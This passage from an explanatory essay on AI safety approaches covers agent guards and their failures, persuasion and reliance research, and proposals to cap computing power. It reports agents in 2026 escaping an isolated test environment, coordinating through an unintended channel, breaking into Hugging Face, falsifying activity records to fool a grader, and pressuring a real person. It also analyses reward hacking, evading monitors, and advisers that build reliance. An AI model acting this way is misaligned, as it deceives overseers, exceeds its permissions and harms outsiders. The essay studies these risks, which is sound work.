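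The household results are less clear. With the veto, the share of tasks that Gemini finished with all safety checks confirmed rose from about 20% to 33%, but the other three agents did slightly or clearly worse. Some of these differences may be noise. In the household advice runs, GPT-5.6-Terra's score fell from 27.5% to 22% even though it never consulted the predictor, so the forecasts can't have caused the drop.

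With the veto, an average digital task also took about 850,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), 6.3 times the 135,000 it took without predictions. Household tasks took just over three times as many as they did without predictions.

### Later steps and corrupted forecasts

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models on recorded runs, having them predict whether the agent's current action or a later one would break a rule. They predicted up to the sixth action in digital work and the third in household tasks. Several models missed many more risky actions when predicting beyond the current one. Their overall accuracy often stayed high, but accuracy is a poor measure when most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all 5 risky ones.

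One simulated household run shows how a veto can fail even after the predictor has detected the danger. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking limit of 0.7, although the danger hadn't changed. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. Each time an agent repeats a blocked proposal, the guard has another chance to approve it by mistake.

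Zhao and colleagues then deliberately replaced the predictor's explanations with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.10 to 88.56, while its completion score fell from 82.41 to 71.92. The veto still received the original verdict on each action, which helps explain why safety did not fall. The agent lost only the explanation that might have helped it find a safe alternative. Gemini became less safe under the same treatment, so explanations sometimes matter for safety.

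Reversing the verdicts gave Qwen a safety score of 90.13 and a completion score of 13.67, and gave Gemini 100 for safety and 4.70 for completion. Most of Qwen's proposed actions were harmless, so the reversed veto blocked most of its work and left it few chances to break rules. A safety score is therefore almost meaningless without a measure of the work done.

In a last variation, the guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked what happened. Qwen scored 84.71 for safety, almost the same as with ordinary forecasts. Knowing the result of the next step was not enough to prevent violations over a whole task.

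### Better results from other guards

Two other groups report larger gains. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict both the immediate and the delayed consequences of an agent's actions. If the risk was too high, the guard sent the agent an explanation and had it revise its plan. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of tasks in which it followed the safety rules rose from 87% to 99% on a set of desktop computer tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on websites containing planted malicious instructions. The agent also completed more tasks with the guard than without it.

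Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a much smaller network to track how risk builds up during a run. It judges an action in about 25 milliseconds, whereas SafePred took more than seven seconds in the same tests. On a benchmark where danger builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs. But the team had trained it on other runs from that benchmark, and on one of the unfamiliar benchmarks the figure was 34.8%. When it guarded a working GPT-5.1 agent, its safety rate was about 73%.

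Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred, and it flagged only 14.7% to 37.5% of unsafe runs, depending on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues instead measured how an agent behaved after receiving the guard's feedback. Even so, SafePred missed most unsafe runs in another group's tests after near-perfect results in its developers' own, so it is not ready to protect anything important.

### What an honest predictor might change

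None of these guards was a Scientist AI. Zhao and colleagues used conventionally trained language models, and in the main runs the predictor was the same model as the agent, so it probably shared the agent's blind spots. A separate predictor trained to estimate what is true might recognise more risks.

Honesty would not fix everything that went wrong. An honest predictor might also have put the risk of pouring the water at 0.45, and the veto would still have allowed the agent to pour it because someone had set the limit at 0.7. A better forecast also would not help an agent that never asks for advice.

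The tests were also easier than the job LawZero has in mind. Chen and colleagues explicitly assumed that the agent had no malicious aims. A superintelligent agent might learn to exploit its guard's mistakes, which is what worries Bengio. These experiments don't show whether Scientist AI would work against such an agent.

### What agents did in 2026

Agents had already behaved far worse outside these experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing on cybersecurity problems had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio's summary of later investigations by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had intended them to have, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack.

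The agents had found a shortcut to the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make those answers look legitimate to an automated grader, which they wrongly believed would inspect their activity records. They also developed ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

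A guard that relied on such records would be judging a false history, so a guard has to observe the agents' actions directly. It also has to consider the agents together, because when hundreds of them share the work, each one's contribution may look harmless by itself. Somebody also has to respond to the warnings. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the wider investigation began only on 19 July.

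Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. A guard that relied on the same false description might have approved the attacks. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities and pressed a real person to accept harmful code. A guard therefore also has to predict how an agent's messages will affect people.

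The harm can be much more ordinary. Lu and Bengio describe an assistant whose user asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. It cancelled the booking of the person at the front and couldn't restore it when the user objected. A guard would have had to recognise that the user had no right to give away someone else's place and that the cancellation might be irreversible.

### Why the agents misbehaved

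OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face attack described agents looking for solutions to their test problems and trying to cheat the evaluation. In September, the company disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour and vows to track it* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a review of how its agents used the internet during training and testing was still under way.

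The same month, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* looked for a cause in how companies train their models. Models first learn to imitate human text, which can pass on human goals, as Bengio and his colleagues had warned. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to improve the models' reasoning and teach them to complete tasks and win human raters' approval. The resulting system searches for whatever earns reward, including deceiving the raters. It also cooperates with other agents if their goals overlap. Bengio expects this behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the training.

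The two explanations fit together. OpenAI describes what the agents were trying to achieve, and Bengio describes why training might produce agents that would go so far to achieve it. Bengio presents his explanation as a set of hypotheses, and the incidents alone can't show how much of the behaviour came from imitation and how much from rewards.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it excuses companies, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted its agents from breaking into outside servers. His warning about responsibility is fair, and poor restrictions clearly contributed to several incidents. But his objection doesn't fit the Hugging Face case well, because those agents had to break out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate.

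Bengio's explanation also suggests a danger in using a guard during training. Suppose an agent gains 10 extra points by breaking a rule and loses 50 if it is caught. On average, it gains points by breaking the rule whenever the guard catches fewer than one violation in five. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training of this kind can make an agent better at evading its monitor, and so less safe.

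### Replacing the estimate with a proof

In a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI, a guard would prove that an action is acceptable instead of estimating its risk. This requires a mathematical model of how actions affect the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks the proof. For example, a proof that a controller will never overload a power line is only as reliable as the model of the grid it uses.

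The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this through its Safeguarded AI programme. It originally planned to support a general-purpose way of building such systems, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for one phase of the machine-learning work. ARIA later cancelled that part because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), leading AI systems had advanced so quickly that improving the mathematical tools made more sense than investing in specialised AI to use them.

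The programme continues under a new director, Nora Ammann, and now concentrates on those tools and their use in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. This goal is more realistic because a program's behaviour is much easier to define exactly than that of people or economies. Proofs about software could help close some of the gaps through which agents escape, but a guard could not use them to determine whether a persuasive message will harm its reader.

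### Actions that never reach the guard

Even a perfect predictor can stop only the actions it checks. Suppose a predictor blocks 99% of the harmful actions it checks, but a fifth of all harmful actions go unchecked. It then stops about 79% of all harmful actions. Making the predictor perfect would raise this share to only 80%, whereas having the original predictor check every action would raise it to 99%.

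Lu and Bengio therefore want several independent controls around the predictor, including strict limits on an agent's permissions. They also suggest a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. The agent couldn't write to this monitor and might not know it was there. But the monitor can only report what it observes, so a person or another system still has to intervene.

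In the thirty-day case, the company would have to place the guard between its research agent and every outside connection before the run began. If the agent took one action a minute, the longest forecasts Zhao and colleagues tested would cover about the next five minutes, and the guard would check 43,200 actions over the run. False alarms on 1% of those actions would stop the work 432 times, or about 14 times a day. Managers who had planned to leave the agent alone would have to handle these interruptions and might be tempted to raise the limit or switch the guard off.

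Outsiders might never learn that they had. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of controls on how companies use AI internally as one of the gaps in UK regulation. A guard inside one company also can't block a rival's unguarded agent.

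## Whether people keep their choices when an AI only informs them

Even if guards stopped agents from doing any harm, people could still lose their say over the future to them. Some people oppose agents for this reason alone. They argue that superhuman agents would leave people with nothing important to do, even if the agents reliably did what people wanted. Agents would make the discoveries and inventions, and people would no longer need to decide anything difficult. They would prefer a superintelligence with no goals of its own, so that people supply all the goals.

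This argument's objection about discovery also applies to oracles. An oracle that tells biologists the cure for a disease takes the discovery away from them, just as an agent would. A static AI could only preserve people's decision about what to do with the cure. Its advantage over an agent therefore depends on whether people who receive its answers still decide for themselves.

### Choosing to delegate

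One reply is that people may freely choose to hand decisions over. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, gives the example of Sarah, a busy woman who asks a friend to do her grocery shopping and choose what he wants. She keeps her autonomy because nobody forced her and she knew what she was agreeing to. This is less clear if she has no time to shop and nobody else to ask. But people already depend on electricity and on each other, so Prunkl thinks what matters is whether a particular dependence is legitimate.

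Consent doesn't settle every case. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* compares people who give up their freedom to AI with someone who tries to sell themselves into slavery. The comparison fits a society that can't take its decisions back, but not a person who lets AI do their shopping and can do it themselves next week. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* argues that a society must authorise certain decisions itself to remain autonomous, although AI may still help prepare policies.

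People may also not want to delegate everything. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that participants judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should have the final say, and that they valued taking part in some activities for their own sake. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), people should be willing to delegate every decision to an AI only if its values almost perfectly match their own and they totally trust its beliefs.

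The reply works as long as people can change their minds, but their options may shrink without anyone intending it. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation in which simulated people repeatedly choose among four actions that are equally valuable in the long run. Each action's value drifts at random. An AI suggests the best one and raises its value by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. After 10,000 steps, the simulated people had almost stopped choosing three of the four actions.

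Small nudges can do this because random changes mostly cancel out. If each random change has size 1, 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 100. The same number of nudges of size 0.005, all in one direction, move it by 50, which is enough to matter.

The simulated people also collected much more reward than they would have without the AI, so some readers might call the result a success. A commenter objected that people want several good options, so an AI that had really learned human values would keep those options open. That criticism is fair, and the simulation assumes that suggestions change what actions are worth. But the AI in the simulation never overruled anyone, so an adviser that takes no actions could have the same effect if its suggestions changed what people wanted.

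### How far a conversation can move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much language models could change people's minds about 707 political issues. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which was told to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

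Supplying information was the most effective tactic. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The false claims probably didn't change people's minds, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. They may be a by-product of making so many claims.

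These results weaken the assumption that an AI doesn't influence people's choices if it only informs them, because supplying information was the most effective way to influence people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

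| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Talking with an AI also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave about 21p more than a comparison group, while those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7p more.

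Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, although two points could decide a close referendum. Someone who consults an AI every day is also exposed to its influence again each time.

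Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The models in these experiments were trying to persuade paid volunteers. A Scientist AI would have no such aim, but a user could ask it which facts would change a particular voter's mind and then send that voter those facts.

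### Following bad advice

People also follow bad advice from systems that aren't trying to persuade them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then switch. They trusted the AI in about a third of the cases where it was wrong, and stuck to their own mistake in about half of those where it was right. Written explanations misled people without AI experience most often, while bar charts were more likely to mislead experienced users.

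*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Suppose people responded at the rates with explanations to an adviser that was right nine times in ten. They would decide correctly in

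0.9 × 0.746 + 0.1 × 0.377 = 0.709,

or about 71% of cases. Someone who always obeyed the adviser would be right in 90%. People would probably learn to trust such a good adviser more, but then they would also be doing less of the deciding. An accurate static AI gives its users a good reason to stop thinking for themselves, even if it never asks them to.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for the most serious problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but at that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them. Actual distortion was rarer, but about one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, carried very little risk.

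### How reliance can grow

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a mathematical model of an AI that can only give advice. Oberman, who is affiliated with LawZero, assumes that a person follows the advice some fraction *ε* of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, the fraction becomes

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ),

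where *η* is how much the message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades.

The AI's reward is its user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, the less helpful answer earns 0.1 points less approval in that round. It also raises *ε* by 0.01 at the start, and the more reliant user then gives 0.01 points more approval in every later round. Each round's points count for 5% less than those of the round before.

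In a session of 15 rounds, an AI that builds reliance at the beginning gains about 0.097 points, less than the 0.1 it loses by doing so. In a session of 16 rounds it gains about 0.102, so it comes out ahead. Oberman's formulas imply that if the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the AI would send about 64 reliance-building messages in a row, after which the person would follow its advice nearly half the time.

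A safety check before release would miss this problem, because each message has only as much influence as the user's current reliance gives it, and that reliance changes over time. Oberman shows that a firm limit on *ε* would bound how much control the user could lose from then on, and that short sessions can remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo the effects of advice the user has already followed.

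A static AI that developers never trained on approval would have no incentive to make people rely on it. Having no memory between conversations might also help, but wiping an AI's memory doesn't change its user's habits, whereas Oberman's reset returns the person's reliance to a fixed level. Reliance can also grow when the AI has no incentive to encourage it. Oberman describes a driver who asks for directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone.

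The model leaves out the possibility that a driver might realise an unusual route means there is traffic ahead and use that information to choose a better route. People who use answers this way keep more control than Oberman's equation allows, and supporters of static AI hope everyone will do the same.

### Institutions that no longer need human judgment

Reliance becomes more serious when whole institutions share it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, who spend it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. States funded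 mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, every company and government would have a reason to replace people, and those that refused would fall behind their rivals. Wages would disappear, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies could ignore its citizens with few consequences. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. Supporting everyone who had lost their wages might also backfire, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep holding elections and living comfortably while gradually losing influence.

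Much of this argument fails if every AI only gives advice. People would still have to drive the trucks, staff the police and sign the orders, so institutions would still need them and officials could still say no. This protection is partial, because people could use an AI's advice to design ordinary machines and software that replace workers.

The argument about judgment applies almost unchanged to an AI that only informs people. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law means, all of which is advice. The argument about competition also applies, since a company whose managers follow good advice immediately will usually beat one whose managers spend a week discussing it. People could keep their jobs but lose most of their say in what those jobs are for.

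People may also find it hard to disagree with the AI. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that people regard as superintelligent. It recommends that citizens use AI's summaries of public opinion to understand themselves better, but never treat the summaries as binding.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own companies and land, so the income that workers lost would go to human owners. This would probably make a few people very powerful. The essay considers either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI about ten times more likely than aligned AI leaving everyone powerless. It also argues that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control and would have strong reasons to prevent it, and that the change would be gradual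 enough for people to respond. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

The point about truthful advisers strongly supports static AI, since leaders would need an honest predictor. But a warning only helps people who can act on it, and a company that slows down alone may lose its business before its rivals agree to do the same. The point about ownership is less reassuring, because if a few owners made all the important decisions, most people would have lost their choices even though humans were still in charge.

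Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios describe how each problem makes the others worse but leave out the people who would fight back. Societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise, so the future could take different paths or the decline could reverse. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. It is less reassuring about AI advice, because people are more likely to protest losing their jobs than getting answers that seem to work.

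### Ways of answering that might protect choice

The managers who want to leave an agent unattended for thirty days could ask an AI whether to start the run. A yes or no would leave them little to decide, but the AI could answer in other ways.

The AI could list options and their likely consequences, such as cancelling the run, shortening it to a week, or going ahead with a guardrail. The managers would then have to weigh speed against risk themselves. However, the list itself has a lot of influence on what they choose. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If the list leaves out an independent audit of the agent, the managers may never think of one. Research on framing and default options supports this concern, while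 the argument that lists protect people's choices rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence.

The AI could instead give only probabilities, as Scientist AI would. It might report an 11% chance that the agent copies itself, leaving the managers to judge whether that risk is acceptable. A published forecast can still change the outcome, though, and managers who ask only about copying won't learn about other dangers. Experiments that show people an AI's uncertainty don't necessarily test the effect of giving probabilities alone. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI's help, but they saw its verdict as well as how certain it was.

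Competing advisers could argue for and against the run, and each might expose the other's mistakes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, each participant heard from only one side at a time. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Two equally fast AIs might cancel each other out, or the one that made more claims might win even if it was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies supplying the AIs could decide which positions the AIs will argue for. Those companies would gain power even if both sides had equal access.

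*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people were less likely to override wrong advice when they saw separate advice based on each type of data than when they saw one combined recommendation. However, the separate advice didn't come from competitors trying to refute each other.

Making the AI's answers short and slow is a simpler measure, and it has the best experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to replies of about 50 words and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. The AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, the best human persuaders in the study, but it still matched them. Short answers also make an AI less useful, because 50 words may be too few to explain why a complicated plan is dangerous.

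## Who would stop others from building agents, and who would control the static system

A static AI's answers don't stop a rival company from building an agent, however careful they are. Every static design leaves that job to people and institutions. Yudkowsky's 2022 post *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody has named anything an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop every other AI from destroying the world. He also saw no way for everyone to limit themselves to weak, safe systems.

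It is hard to prove that no such act exists, and governments have restricted other dangerous technologies without help from AI. But a country that stops alone achieves little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

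### Aguirre's limits on computing

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes closing the gap by limiting computing power while still allowing most AI tools. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level but does nothing else. A system with all three properties could replace people outright and design its own successors. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws could require it to do what the fern wants, but the fern would hardly control the company.

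The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways the present race could end. Governments could stop it, one competitor could win and stop the rest, the competitors could destroy each other's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects all but the first to bring war or loss of control.

He therefore proposes two hard caps. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the second cap is about the speed of 100,000 of them. At that speed, a training run would reach the first cap in about 116 days. Companies would have to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ per second.

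The count includes all the computation that went into a model. If a developer spent 6 × 10²⁶ operations on one model and used its answers to train another with 5 × 10²⁶, the second would count as 1.1 × 10²⁷ and exceed the cap. Without this rule, someone could train an agent on a large oracle's answers with little additional compute.

Aguirre would use the chips to help with enforcement, which is feasible because only a few companies make them. A chip could stop working unless an outside authority regularly renewed its licence. Timing a chip's signed reply to a message could also show roughly where the chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

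The caps are a backstop, and graded rules would cover most systems. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
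| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent off-switch |
| RT-4 | Above either cap | Banned | Banned |

Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm their systems caused even if nobody proved them careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for ordinary liability instead.

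A superhuman oracle might belong in RT-3 if it would make a good agent, even though a general, intelligent system that doesn't act would seem to fit RT-2. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks, and as passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification. Adding a scaffold is a modest modification, so such an oracle might not count as passive. RT-3 seems right, since the danger depends partly on what others could do with the oracle. If training it took more than 10²⁷ operations, nobody would be allowed to build it, even though it never acts.

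In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives, Aguirre welcomes passive oracles below the caps, along with narrow systems and general ones at human level. He thinks people with such tools could achieve nearly everything they want from AGI, though some cures would come later. He describes tools as inherently less dangerous than AGI, without calling them safe, and compares tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

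### A treaty or the threat of sabotage

Draft treaties with computing caps go back at least to Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written one with far lower limits than Aguirre's. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below what some leading models of 2025 used, and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

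The United States and China would run the treaty together, each with a veto, and inspectors from both would have to approve each monitored run in person. Members would restrict research that makes AI more capable. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that countries would keep such promises without the threat of force. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that might give one country dominance or escape its control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would start with spying and covert interference in training, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb it only as a last resort. Moving a data centre underground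 would help little, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁴ operations | Whatever rivals will tolerate |
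| Oversight begins at | 10²⁵ | 10²² | No fixed number |
| Main enforcement | Chip licences, courts, later a treaty | Inspections, sanctions, disruption | Spying and sabotage |
| A very large static AI | Allowed below the cap, with a safety case | Banned without an exemption | A likely target |

None of the three plans would make it easy to build a static superintelligence. Scher and colleagues' treaty would treat any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not the resulting system would act. It would also restrict monitored runs to approved training methods, so LawZero would need permission even to test its new training objective at medium scale. Exemptions are possible, but either the United States or China could veto them.

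A state that built a static superintelligence under the threat of sabotage would have trouble reassuring its rivals. They would see a data centre but not know whether the system inside acted. Even if inspectors confirmed that it didn't, rivals could still fear the weapons the state might build with the system's answers. Hendrycks and colleagues say a controlled superintelligence threatens other states' survival, just as an uncontrolled one does.

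The main advantage of sabotage is that it is the only one of these methods that needs no agreement. But to use it, a state must recognise a dangerous project in time and judge correctly how its rival will react. Aguirre expects such attacks to continue until the competitors can no longer build AI or can no longer attack, and he thinks either outcome would probably take a catastrophic war.

### Secret projects and cheaper training

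Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a moratorium without verification would be ineffective, because militaries want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that verification is practical because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could find through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose inspections, to separate threatening projects from ordinary ones, so the two groups disagree more about what happens after a violation than about whether anyone can detect it.

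Monitoring would still be a large job. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors who watched only those developers would probably miss most of it.

A country could also leave the treaty openly and start training at once. Scher and colleagues concede that allowing chips to exist makes this possible, and that other countries might have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give those countries a decade or more of warning, but Scher and colleagues rejected this option because people would lose the AI they already use.

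Every plan based on computing faces a harder problem, which is that training a model to a given ability takes fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so a developer could train it without telling anyone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the improvement at about sixfold a year, which would shorten this to about two and a half years. Chips also become cheaper. In an older projection, the think tank CNAS expected the cost of reaching any given ability to fall about a thousandfold in five years.

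Aguirre's cap already looks too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The cap would have allowed more than ten times as many. Aguirre foresaw that better methods might require lower caps, or make computation a poor measure altogether.

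Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes training cheaper. They think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But governments would then be monitoring scientists for their knowledge. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it may give one to ten people control of superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is decades away, because people would then live under the restrictions for a long time before the danger was near.

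*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing power only as a first filter to decide which models need closer testing. This is reasonable for ordinary regulation but doesn't solve the enforcement problem, because a regulator can't test a model it doesn't know about.

### What the law reached by December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected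 103 to 306 models to exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Cheaper training is a reason to lower the threshold, but Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to supervise ever more models or keep raising it.

Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main terms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of that threshold. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start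 of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws bans a system for being an agent. Whether they apply depends on the model's size or risk and on the size of its developer. The EU's Act comes closest to addressing agency, because it lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors the Commission may consider when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. That finding adds duties but doesn't ban the model. Aguirre criticised the Act for exempting military AI and for never treating superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

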